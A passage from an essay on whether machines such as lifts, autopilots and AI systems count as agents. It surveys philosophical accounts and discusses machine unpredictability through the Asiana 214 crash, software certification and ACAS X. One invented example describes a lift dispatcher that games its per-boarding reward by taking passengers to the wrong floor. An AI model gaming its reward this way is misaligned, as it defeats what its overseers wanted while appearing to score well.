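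Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use autonomy and efficacy, but their other two dimensions are *goal complexity* (how intricate a system's goals are) and *generality* (how many kinds of task it can handle). They rate each dimension from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect nothing outside the game. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for both but 2 for generality, because it only drives.

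They do not rate a lift, but their scheme gives 3 for efficacy to a system with limited effects in a physical environment, which seems to fit a lift. They gave the same rating to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, when it had access to tools. The lift would score about 1 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, whereas Claude scored 4 and 3. None of these ratings depends on how a system got its policy. That suits their purpose of helping governments and companies decide how much oversight a system needs, because a lift with bad rules is equally dangerous whether the rules came from training or from an engineer.

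### The thermostat as a "delegated system"

In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) sets a minimum requirement for agency and allows for degrees above it. Ferreira counts a system as an agent only if it has all five of these, at least in part: lasting commitments, perception of its situation, an appraisal of how much the situation matters, selection of behaviour within limits, and feedback that can lead it to revise what it does.

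Ferreira concludes that a thermostat is not an agent. Its temperature setting works as a minimal *mandate*, a record of what somebody has authorised it to do and can cancel. It gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching. But it only compares the temperature with a threshold and never assesses how much the result matters. Ferreira therefore calls it a "delegated system", one that works on a person's behalf without meeting the minimum for agency.

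A lift under collective control would presumably belong in the same category. It answers calls in floor order whether the person waiting is a surgeon going to an emergency or a child pressing buttons for fun.

An autopilot is harder to exclude. Ferreira's appraisal condition requires a system to interpret its current input in light of something it has kept, and to weigh how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed rule. An autopilot with integral control keeps a total of past errors and responds more strongly to a large error than to a small one. Ferreira could answer that a graded response is still the output of a fixed formula. Even so, the autopilot comes closer to meeting the condition than the thermostat does, and partial credit for appraisal might be enough to make it an agent. Ferreira recommends marking borderline scores that could change a classification and, where useful,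 giving the alternative result.

Among newer systems, Ferreira classes a chatbot with no memory between conversations as a delegated system. A chat assistant with lasting memory and tools barely qualifies as an agent, because what it remembers can affect what it raises or postpones. An AI system that writes and tests software qualifies more easily, since it checks the risks of consequential steps and changes course when a test fails. Ferreira's classifications depend on how a system is organised when it runs, whereas Butlin's depend on how it was trained. If developers had trained the software-writing system only to imitate records of another system's work, Ferreira could still count it as an agent, but Butlin would class it with the copied lift.

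## The view that neither kind of machine is an agent

Some philosophers deny that any machine in use today is an agent, whether engineers wrote its rules or training produced its policy. They argue that machines have no standards of their own to meet, that machines have no reasons for what they do, or that the agency people see in machines belongs to the people who build and use them. Few of these philosophers think a machine could never be an agent, so their arguments also indicate what a machine would need to be one.

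### Norms of the system's own

A bacterium that fails to find food dies, but a lift is not harmed by failing to reach the fifth floor. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) make this kind of difference central to agency. They require an agent to regulate its activity in relation to norms, in addition to meeting the conditions of individuality and activity that Abel and colleagues borrowed from them. On their definition, an agent helps to keep itself in existence by adjusting its exchanges with its surroundings.

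A norm here is a standard by which things can go well or badly. Nothing goes well or badly for a stone that rolls down a hill. But a cell is always breaking down and has to take in food to rebuild itself. Taking in enough food is a success for the cell, not just in an observer's opinion, because the cell would soon cease to exist without it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that in self-maintaining systems goals take the place of equilibria. A cup of tea cools to room temperature and stays there. A cell in that kind of balance with its surroundings would be dead, so a living cell has to keep working to stay out of it.

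A lift's motor and rules barely change when it stands idle for a month, whereas use wears it out. An autopilot is a slightly harder case because holding altitude helps it survive. If it let the aircraft sink into the ground, the crash would destroy it too. But its survival has no influence on how it regulates anything, since it would hold an altitude that led straight into a mountain.

The researchers set the Amsterdam lift dispatcher's standard by deducting points whenever passengers had to wait. Losing points did the program no damage, and if the researchers had reversed the plus and minus signs, it would have learned to keep people waiting. A bacterium's need for food can't be reversed in this way, because a bacterium that avoided all food would die.

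Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also use the bacterium to argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency. The bacterium keeps adjusting its behaviour to survive, whereas an AI system works towards objectives that people gave it and cannot go beyond its training. They judge agency by interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, the criteria that Floridi and Sanders used to count machines as agents.

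They are right that people supply the objectives, but the contrast they draw in flexibility is less convincing. A language model's responses change with the text in front of it even when its parameters stay fixed, and a bacterium inherits most of its responses. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) uses single-celled organisms as an example of systems that maintain themselves without the kind of autonomy an agent needs. According to the paper, such an organism's reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is, not on anything it has learned. So people who agree that today's AI systems are not agents can still disagree about bacteria.

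The obvious objection is that self-maintenance may not be the only source of norms. A hunger striker acts against her own survival, but by her own standard. A chess player who gives away her queen has made a mistake, though she is in no danger. If Butlin is right, a system's history of learning can also set a standard by which it does well or badly.

Barandiaran could answer that norms begin with survival but need not all be about survival. His 2025 paper traces agency from the simplest self-maintaining cells up to human autonomy. On this view, the chess player can care about chess because she is a living thing to whom things already mattered. That may be how human norms arose, but it doesn't show that norms can't arise in other ways. The argument from self-maintenance is most persuasive as an account of one clear case, in which the standard cannot be separated from the system it applies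 to.

Barandiaran and his co-authors say that their definition is not restricted to living organisms. A machine might meet it if its parts were always decaying, if it had to gather energy and materials to replace them, and if it changed its behaviour as supplies ran low. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger does a little of this, but if it fails to get there, it stays intact until somebody charges it. Resisting being switched off would not by itself qualify a language model either, because its stored numbers do not decay while it is off.

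### Acting for reasons

A machine that rebuilt itself might still have no reasons for what it did. On the standard theory of action, somebody acts only if what she does is intentional under at least one description. The idea of being intentional *under a description* comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A passenger who presses the button for floor 5 also lights the lamp behind the button, adds a stop to the journey and delays a man who is going to floor 8. These all describe one act, which was intentional under the description "pressing the button" but perhaps not under "delaying the man".

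Donald Davidson added in 1963 that a reason explains an action by causing it. Suppose the passenger's dentist and an old friend of hers both have offices on the fifth floor. She has two reasons to go there, but today she is going only because of her toothache. On Davidson's account, her wish to see the dentist caused her to press the button, and her fondness for her friend did not.

Causation is not enough. Suppose a man wants to set off the lift's alarm as a prank and believes that the red button will do it. The thought makes him so nervous that his hand jerks and hits the button. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not press the button intentionally. The theory therefore requires causation *in the right way*, and philosophers have never agreed on what that is.

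A lift's stop at floor 5 can be described in many ways. The lift lets the passenger out, uses electricity and delays the man going to floor 8. On the standard theory, the stop is an action only if the lift meant to do at least one of these things. An engineer can explain why lifts answer calls in floor order, but those are engineers' reasons for the rule, not the lift's.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing AI systems cannot act intentionally either, because they have no mental states. She makes part of her case on Dennett's own ground, by distinguishing three versions of the view that a thing has mental states if people can treat it as having them:

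- On the weak version, it is enough that taking the intentional stance is *possible*. This lets in far too much, since anyone can say that a volcano wants to spew lava.
- On the strong version, taking the stance must be *necessary* to explain what the thing does. This may exclude humans, whose behaviour somebody could in principle explain by describing their neurons.
- On the moderate version, taking the stance must be *useful* for explanation. Semler thinks that this is the most plausible version and the closest to Dennett's.

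Semler argues that the stance is useful only if the supposed beliefs and desires are fairly stable. Chatbots do badly by this standard, since they state falsehoods with confidence and can give a very different answer after a small change in the wording of a question. In her view, the training data, the user's wording and the way the model generates text explain this behaviour better than a false belief or a wish to deceive would. She considers the objection that people are inconsistent too, and replies that their inconsistencies stand out against many consistent beliefs. Where this background is missing, as with a pathological liar, she says it becomes difficult to say what the person believes.

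Defenders of AI agency can reply with a *functional* account of belief, which defines a belief by what produces it, how it combines with other states and what it leads to, not by what it is made of. The "5" stored in a lift's controller has a very small functional role. Pressing a button puts it there and it makes the car stop, but the lift can't use it for anything else.

The AI agent booking a lift repair makes more use of what it finds out than the lift does. Having recorded that the repair firm is full until Monday, it may look for another firm, or book Monday if the manager drops the deadline. This record resembles a belief much more than the lift's "5" does, because it can serve different goals, as Dung requires of a belief.

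Semler describes her own approach to moral agency as functionalist and argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, but she disputes that existing systems perform the role of a believer well enough. Part of her evidence is that ChatGPT's outputs are easier to explain as predictions of the next word. But this explanation is much too general for the building manager to use in predicting whether her AI agent will try a second firm. Semler herself warns against a similar mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. An example would be saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings.

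Her evidence about instability is stronger, but it comes from chatbots of 2024 and earlier, so it cannot settle the question for later systems. To pass her test, an AI system would need apparent beliefs and goals that stayed the same when someone reworded a request. They would also have to explain its behaviour more simply than its design does and accurately predict what it would do in many situations.

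### Whether anything is up to the machine

Richard Taylor objected to calling acid an agent because it is never *up to* the acid whether zinc dissolves. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier makes the same idea a condition on agency. She takes this condition from the philosopher Helen Steward, who defines agents as entities that things can be up to. Van Lier complains that Floridi and Sanders start from a definition on which an earthquake is an agent, so that "agent" means little more than "cause". This is a bit unfair, because they require agents to be adaptable, which would seem to exclude earthquakes.

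For Steward, an agent *settles* things that did not have to happen as they did. A hungry animal has to eat fairly soon, but it can settle when to eat, which way to go and how to hold the food. Many animals are therefore agents even though they settle very little about what they need. Van Lier adds that what is up to an individual depends on its history as well as its nature and surroundings.

She calls the result "indeterminate determinability", a phrase from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A person has a settled style, so people who know her well can usually say roughly how she will behave, but she can always depart from that style. Randomness alone would not have the same effect. A lift that chose its next floor by rolling dice would be hard to predict, but the choice still would not be up to the lift.

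The condition is harder to apply to complicated machines. Van Lier discusses "self-driving laboratories", in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and has a robot carry them out. Compared with a machine that only runs experiments, such a laboratory seems autonomous. But people chose its field of research and much of its method, so one could also say that they have automated more of the work. Van Lier does not choose between these descriptions. She also leaves open whether language models are agents, and asks, for example, whether a model can decline to respond or start anything without a prompt.

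Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more definite. They contrast a human with an electric door, which also interacts with its surroundings but has no say in how. Even a cat has some say. It may be up to the cat whether it scratches the sofa, though not whether it sheds hair. They set a threshold for agency with these requirements:

- The system has a history of its own that it can draw on.
- It has a range of possible behaviour that grows as it learns.
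- Its history and abilities, together with its surroundings, influence what it does, and its actions change them in turn.
- While pursuing the goals it started with, it can form new ones.

Their example of a new goal is a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone, and then tries to crack open all sorts of other things.

A lift clearly falls short of this threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that the language models of 2024 did too, even with tools, because people still prescribed what they should do and learn. They make an exception for the characters in Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each character is controlled by a language model, has memories, makes plans and acts on its past experiences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that these characters fit their model inside the simulation, although Park and colleagues do not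 claim that the characters are genuine agents. An open environment would be a harder test, since the characters already retrieved wrong memories and invented events in a closed one.

The main difficulty for this view is deciding when something really is up to a system. Van Lier avoids the question of whether prior causes make everything inevitable. She says only that it makes sense to call a system an agent if things *appear* to be up to it. But an electric door might appear to decide when to open to someone who doesn't know about motion sensors. The threshold she and Muñoz-Gil propose, whether a system's history changes its goals, is more useful because an observer can check it.

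### Moral agency without consciousness

Formosa and colleagues deny that existing AI systems have basic agency, so they also doubt that these systems are moral agents. They think the systems lack much more than self-maintenance. On their account, a fully autonomous agent can reflect critically on its values and revise them, and it acts on values that are its own rather than the result of manipulation or oppression. They compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, since training imposes an AI system's "values" and the system cannot examine them. This comparison supports their point about autonomy better than their denial of agency, because people with an oppressive upbringing still act, even if they may lack full autonomy.

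On the usual philosophical view, which Formosa and colleagues take from Himma, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and understand basic moral concepts. Both abilities are thought to require consciousness. A bear that takes campers' food is conscious and acts with a purpose, but it is not a moral agent because it does not know that stealing is wrong.

Formosa and colleagues use four levels of "ethical agent" proposed by the philosopher James Moor to see whether a machine without consciousness might qualify. Their example is a toaster, but the table illustrates the levels with invented examples from a lift.

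| Level | What it takes | A lift at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Being able to cause good or harm | Its doors can crush a hand |
| Implicit ethical agent | A design that takes good or harm into account | Its doors reopen when they touch a hand |
| Explicit ethical agent | Working out what to do from ethical principles | It weighs a slow passenger's need for help against the delay to everyone else |
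| Full ethical agent | All this with consciousness, intentionality and free will | It does the same consciously, and could freely have chosen otherwise |

Nothing at the first two levels is a moral agent in any interesting sense. An explicit ethical agent might be a moral agent to a limited degree, but only if it could identify what matters morally in many kinds of new situations. A lift that could reason only about its doors would not qualify. Formosa and colleagues suggest that designers could try to build such a system by combining general ethical principles with training on examples, and that it might also need some way to sense and respond to the world.

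They present this as a possibility worth exploring and accept that what looks like moral deliberation may be only sophisticated pattern matching. If the possibility is real, a system without consciousness could have moral duties to people although nobody had any to it, because in their view others can owe duties to a thing for its own sake only if it is conscious. A bear is in the opposite position, since it is wrong to torture a bear but the bear has no duties itself.

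This proposal is in tension with their case against basic agency. They deny that current AI systems are agents partly because people supply the systems' objectives. But people would also supply the ethical principles for an explicit ethical agent. If a system cannot act at all because its goals come from outside, it is hard to see how it could act morally, even in a limited way.

### Agency that belongs to people

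An app that monitors someone's mental health may recognise warning signs that no programmer listed. If the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and suggest a helpline. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that nobody can make sense of this behaviour from the software alone, without knowing that the designers wanted people to seek help and preferred false alarms to missed cases. She concludes that agency in an AI system consists partly of human goals.

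Popa allows that AI systems may have some agency. She accepts Barandiaran's three conditions, but holds that a system can have minimal agency by following somebody else's norm. In her view, AI systems lack moral agency because more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue goals of their own. An AI system may set itself smaller goals, but these serve the larger ones that people built into it.

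Popa decides whose goal an organism is pursuing by asking where the goal came from, while Barandiaran asks what it does for the organism. The difference shows in her discussion of artificial organisms. Suppose scientists made one that had to feed itself and could reproduce. By Barandiaran's definition, it would presumably have norms of its own as soon as it had to maintain itself. Popa would still explain its behaviour by the aims of the research project, for instance if the scientists had let it reproduce because this was cheaper than making each generation from scratch.

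Popa concentrates on human goals partly because engineers can compare what a trained system did with what they wanted it to do, even when they can't trace the operations that led to it. She also wants an account of agency that keeps people responsible for such systems.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, has defended a related view with several co-authors. According to Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, she regards computer systems as *moral entities* but not moral agents. She considers them moral entities because people have built intentions into them. Unlike a hammer, a search engine contains its programmers' instructions for responding to whatever a user types.

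Johnson finds a "triad of intentionality" in what a computer does, combining that of the designer, the system and the user. Her idea applies easily to a lift. The engineers intended it to answer calls in floor order, the controller contains that rule, and the passenger intends to reach floor 5. The controller's contribution depends entirely on the other two. Its "intentionality" is only how it functions, whereas the engineers and the passenger have beliefs and desires.

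Johnson and Merel Noorman accept that machines can be agents in two limited senses. Machines can have effects in combination with people, and they can act *for* people, as an online trading system does the work of a stockbroker. But they argue that doing a person's job does not make a machine a moral agent. A traffic light and a traffic officer both direct traffic, yet only the officer can choose freely how to act, which Johnson and Noorman consider necessary for moral agency. Johnson holds that no artefact can have this freedom. Tollon objects that this makes moral agency depend on whether even humans have free will, which philosophers have disputed for centuries.

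The sociologist Bruno Latour would call the traffic light an actor, because for him an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, quote his complaint that if only people with intentions can act, "it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket, a door closer" could act. Without a door-closer on an office door in winter, people have to shut the door themselves or the office gets cold. A lift is an actor by the same test, since few people would rent a flat on the thirtieth floor without one.

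Latour and Johnson would both describe a lift journey as the joint work of a machine, its engineers and its passenger, but they disagree about whether these participants have the same status. Latour applies the same test to people and door-closers, whereas Johnson and Noorman say it is a category mistake to treat humans and artefacts as interchangeable parts of a moral action. Latour therefore gives only partial support to people who deny that machines are agents. He rejects the assumption that agency is located inside an individual, but he rejects it for humans too, and he is willing to say that a door-closer acts.

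Timaite and Castelle, following the sociologist Monica Casper, argue that Latour's approach can hide the power and responsibility of the people behind a machine. But they also reject the idea that agency is a property of an individual, and see it as a status that people give one another by holding each other answerable. They call the belief that agency is a property of an AI model "incoherent", and think it equally nonsensical to say that a model's agency is increasing.

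They checked six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s, including the leading textbook's and Franklin and Graesser's. Every definition required an agent to control its behaviour and direct it towards some result. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, an obligation to return favours, while the other five describe an agent that could exist alone.

Timaite and Castelle suggest testing today's AI agents by asking users whether they would blame or praise the system for what it did, whether they consider it truly answerable, and whether it could owe them something, as a friend who accepts a gift may owe one in return. If these questions sound absurd, the system has little agency in the relational sense. To pass, it would need people or the law to hold it accountable consistently. Timaite and Castelle treat California's decisions to grant and withdraw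 permission for driverless cars to operate as a way of licensing agency within limits.

Timaite and Castelle go too far in calling the view they reject "incoherent". Being poisonous is relational too, since chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people in ordinary amounts. Yet this depends on a substance in the chocolate that chemists can measure. Agency could likewise depend both on a system's abilities and on how others treat it. An official deciding whether to license a driverless car will want to know how well it drives, which is a fact about the car. Timaite and Castelle also accept that language models *are* agents for the researchers who treat them as capable of deceit. On their account, one model can be an agent in one laboratory and not in the next, so the account can't help anyone decide which laboratory is right.

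### Goals that nobody gave the machine

Systems that pursue goals nobody gave them seem to be counterexamples to Popa's and Johnson's views. For example, an AI agent may check a repair firm's calendar when nobody has told it to. Popa can easily explain this case, because checking the calendar serves the manager's goal of getting the lift repaired.

A learned goal that works against what people wanted is harder for Popa to explain. Suppose researchers reward a lift dispatcher each time a passenger boards. Passengers who get out at the wrong floor soon board again, so the dispatcher learns to take them to the wrong floor. This does not serve the researchers' goal of getting people where they want to go, or anyone else's goal. Popa would say that the dispatcher has failed by the standard of the researchers' goal and that they need to improve its design. That is surely right as a judgement of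 the dispatcher, but the researchers' goal does not explain why it keeps stopping at the wrong floor. The explanation is the reward they wrote, which did not capture that goal.

This example also counts against Johnson's claim that the intentions of designers and users wholly determine how a computer system behaves. People caused the dispatcher's behaviour by choosing the reward, but nobody intended that behaviour. This doesn't show that the dispatcher has a goal of its own, however. Barandiaran would point out that the dispatcher gains nothing from repeated boardings.

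A more general problem is that people also act on goals that others have set. If the manager asks an assistant to book the repair, the assistant is pursuing the manager's goal, but the assistant still makes the telephone call. Popa's best answer is that the assistant has other goals, such as keeping her job, and could refuse. This suggests that the origin of a goal matters less than whether the system has goals of its own to weigh against it. On this view, to have more than minimal agency, a machine would have to be able to accept or reject a goal in light of other goals that were not simply part of its instructions. An AI agent that declined a request because its developers had trained it to decline such requests would not clearly meet this requirement.

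### The same verdict for lifts and AI

These arguments apply equally to lifts and AI systems. Neither an ordinary lift nor a language model has to keep itself in existence. If Semler is right, neither has beliefs or desires to act on. People decided what the lift was for, just as they decided what to train the model to do and what task to give it. Anyone who denies on these grounds that AI systems are agents must therefore also deny that lifts are, and cannot use these grounds to show that AI is something new.

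An autopilot and an AI agent both count as agents if an agent needs only a feedback loop, and neither counts if an agent must be able to die. Under either definition, the two machines don't differ in agency, so the Lemmy commenter who saw no difference between a lift and a computer that makes decisions could accept either conclusion.

Some of these philosophers do distinguish the two kinds of machine, but they have to use a criterion other than who sets the goals. Popa reserves minimal agency for systems that can cope with situations their designers did not specify, which would exclude an ordinary lift. People set the goals of both the lift and the mental health app, but the app can recognise signs that nobody listed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make an exception for the characters in Smallville because these have memories and plans that change with experience. Both distinctions depend on how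 flexibly a system responds and how much it learns, and a system could be very flexible and learn a great deal while still working entirely towards goals that people set.

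## Whether unpredictability sets AI systems apart

People call machines unpredictable for at least four reasons, and chance is probably the least important. One reply in the Lemmy thread about lifts said that AI is too unpredictable to compare with a lift because its outputs depend partly on chance. On this view, a lift is *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs in the same starting state always produce the same result, whereas an AI system is random. This distinction would be convenient because nobody would need a theory of agency to apply it.

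### Four properties

- *Randomness*: the same input in the same state can produce different outputs.
- *Sensitivity to input*: a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.
- *Opacity*: nobody can read off from the machine's inner workings why it produced a particular output.
- *Incomplete specification*: nobody wrote down what the machine should do in every situation it may meet.

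A lift that picked its next floor by rolling an eight-sided die would have only the first property. In an eight-storey building, anyone could work out that the lift has a one in eight chance of going next to the floor a passenger wants and will take eight rolls on average to get there. Nobody would be puzzled about why it went to floor 3. If anything, the die makes the lift less of an agent, because its movements no longer depend on where anybody asked to go.

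An ordinary lift can be very sensitive to the timing of input. Suppose a car is going up to floor 20 and somebody on floor 6 presses "up". If she presses just before the car gets there, it stops for her. If she presses a second later, she may have to wait while it goes to the top and comes back. Collective control involves no chance, and anyone who knows its rules can explain both outcomes.

A language model normally has all four properties, but its developers can remove the randomness. In *sampling*, a program picks each next word partly at random, so a word the model gave a probability of 0.4 comes up about four times in ten. With sampling off, the program always picks the most probable word, so the same request gets the same reply, apart from occasional differences caused by how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. Even with sampling on, the "random" numbers usually come from a formula,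 and an engineer who records its starting value can replay the same choices.

Switching off sampling does not make the model easier to understand. Its billions of parameters stay the same, and it is just as hard to explain why they gave one word a probability of 0.4 and another 0.3. A slight change in the wording of the request may still produce a very different answer.

| Machine | Random? | Sensitive to input? | Opaque? | Incompletely specified? |
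|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift under collective control | No | Yes, at certain moments | No | No, if it is the only lift |
| Lift that picks floors by dice | Yes | No, it ignores the buttons | No | No |
| Language model with sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model without sampling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing one setting can remove the randomness from a language model's output, but that does not seem enough to put the model in the same category as a lift. So if unpredictability separates AI systems from lifts, the difference must lie in opacity or incomplete specification.

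### A fixed rule that surprised three pilots

Systems that follow fixed rules can also be hard to predict for the people who work with them. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a sea wall at San Francisco airport. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had misunderstood a device that was working normally.

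According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode he hoped would bring it down faster. But the aircraft was below the altitude the crew had selected, so the autopilot began a climb towards that altitude. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

The 777 also has an *autothrottle*, which adjusts engine thrust to keep the aircraft at a selected speed. When the pilot pulled the levers back, the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control speed. A display in front of each pilot showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

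The levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109, below the 137 the crew had selected. Roger Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the case, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots later told investigators they believed the autothrottle should have engaged automatically and kept the aircraft at the selected speed.

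They had some reason to believe this, because the 777 has a "wake-up" feature that engages the autothrottle if the speed stays below a certain minimum for one second. The feature does not work in HOLD mode. Boeing had introduced HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust temporarily without having to disengage the autothrottle, as older models required.

Many of the other 777 pilots investigators spoke to did not know about this exception either. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, the training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise on the wake-up feature did not show it. One instructor at the airline had encountered the exception several times and taught his students about it, including the pilot flying that day, but his warning never appeared in the company's manuals.

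Another little-known rule might have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. The crew switched one off but left the other on.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, failed to monitor their speed properly and delayed abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automatic systems, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of them, among the contributing factors. So the crew's surprise is only part of the explanation. Cox points out that the day was clear, the runway was in full view, and 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and the pilots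 advancing the throttles.

The investigators treated predictability as partly a design problem. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* quotes the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that good design includes "minimizing surprises and uncertainties".

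### Confusion over autopilot modes

The Asiana crew were tired and under stress, but pilots can misunderstand automation in calmer conditions too. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment with ten captains and ten first officers who regularly flew the Boeing 747-400. Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. The researchers inserted several events into the flight, including false changes in the mode display, and afterwards tested the pilots' understanding of the modes.

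Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes one of these events, using results that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode in which it would not start its descent at the planned point. Only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the correct mode in time. Of the other 16, 9 looked directly at the wrong mode on the display and did nothing. Many were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

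Looking at the display was not enough for a pilot who did not know what the mode would make the aircraft do. The experiment cannot show how often this happens on ordinary flights, because it involved only 20 pilots from two American airlines and the researchers chose events likely to cause trouble. But the pilots were experienced and flew this aircraft for a living, so their mistakes are good evidence that a deterministic machine can confuse its regular users.

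Whether a machine surprises someone depends on what that person knows, so a confusing machine need not have even a little agency. The HOLD exception surprised the Asiana crew but would not have surprised the instructor who had encountered it before. If surprise were enough for agency, the autothrottle would have been an agent for the crew and not for the instructor.

The surprises also all came from rules that people had written. Cox writes that on flight 214 the automation "worked exactly as designed". Boeing's engineers had written the rule that disabled the wake-up feature, and they had a reason for it. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 also faced a rule that they did not fully understand. In such cases an investigator can find the rule, ask why it is there and recommend changing it.

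### Checking software against requirements

Aviation engineers rely on being able to find such rules when they check software. They begin with what the aircraft has to do and derive more and more detailed requirements from it, until each is specific enough for a programmer to write the code. For an autopilot that has to level off at a selected altitude, a simplified chain might look like this:

1. *Aircraft*: it must not climb past the selected altitude by more than a set amount.
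2. *Autopilot*: it must start to level off early enough, given the rate of climb.
3. *Software*: it must switch to the levelling mode when the remaining height is less than the climb rate multiplied by a fixed time.
4. *Code*: a line that compares these two numbers.

DO-178C, the American standard for airborne software, prescribes a method that lets a reviewer trace a line of code up to the aircraft's requirement or check that some code carries out a given requirement. Engineers also write tests for each requirement, and somebody has to explain the purpose of any line that does not trace to a requirement. The standard requires more thorough checks where a failure would be more dangerous.

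The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose first version dates from 2024, explains why trained networks do not fit. A designer normally derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can justify the step, but with a trained network "those links are broken". The lowest level consists of thousands of numbers, or far more, used in simple arithmetic, and nobody can trace any of them to something the aircraft has to do.

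The Amsterdam lift dispatcher illustrates the problem, though it never had to meet aviation standards. Its researchers could trace the code that multiplies and adds the network's numbers, and check its arithmetic. But if one of those numbers were 0.37, no document would explain why it wasn't 0.41. The dispatcher learned to send fewer lifts per call when the building was busy. The researchers discovered this rule by observing the dispatcher's behaviour, and a reviewer would have no obvious place to look for it in the network.

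Large conventional programs can also be opaque. Perhaps no one person understands all the software on a modern airliner, but different people can each follow their own part, and the requirements describe how the parts fit together. Researchers are developing ways to work out what parts of a trained network do, which may make networks less opaque. For now, the difference between networks and conventional programs is large enough that regulators have to look for other kinds of evidence.

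Testing is the obvious substitute, and the FAA suggests stress-testing the trained component extensively, then testing the system and the whole aircraft. It also warns that engineers may be unable to identify in advance how such a component could go wrong, which makes the consequences hard to analyse.

For the most critical functions, testing alone would take far too long. Regulators conventionally expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By a standard statistical rule, if engineers see no failures in *n* hours of representative testing, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on a single aircraft. Engineers could test many copies at once or use simulations, but they would then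 have to show that the simulations were realistic. Tracing helps avoid this problem because it gives engineers a reason to expect correct behaviour in situations they never tested.

The FAA does not clearly separate two of the four properties. It describes networks that no longer learn as "fixed and deterministic", but later calls for testing tools that can handle "the stochastic nature of AI", meaning its randomness. It may have meant that training relies on statistics. Still, a fully deterministic network could create the same difficulty, because the reviewer has no written reason for each number.

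### ACAS X

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers designed the logic of the older version, TCAS, around particular scenarios. According to the FAA, the newer ACAS X replaced that logic with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". ACAS X falls somewhere between an autopilot with hand-written rules and a trained network.

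To build the system, engineers wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assigned a penalty to each undesirable outcome, such as a collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then calculated the expected penalty for each possible instruction in a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and selects the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

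In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and any alert carries a penalty of 1. Suppose the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 20,000 if the system instructs the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 1.5 with one (0.5 for the remaining risk plus 1 for the alert), so the system issues the instruction. If the other aircraft is further away, the chances might be 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The expected penalty is then 0.5 without an alert and 1.1 with one, so the system issues no alert.

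No engineer decided that the pilot should climb in the first situation, so ACAS X resembles a trained network in one respect. But engineers wrote down the model and the cost function, and anyone who has them can repeat the calculation and check an entry in the table. Because the table does not change in flight, its developers could examine it as a fixed object, and they ran it through many simulated encounters to find where it gave poor instructions.

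A trained network is usually harder to check. Researchers may know exactly how they rewarded it, but training does not guarantee that it will choose the best action by that standard, and there may be no independent calculation to compare its choices with. ACAS X can still go wrong, because a correctly calculated entry in its table could be a bad instruction if the model behind it is inaccurate, for example if real pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes.

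The FAA's phrase "machine learning" makes ACAS X sound more like an agent than it would be on Butlin's account. Butlin denies agency to a planner that works from a model its programmer supplied, and ACAS X fits that description fairly well. Its behaviour is incompletely specified, in that nobody wrote each response, but Butlin would not count it as an agent for that reason alone.

### What the regulators propose

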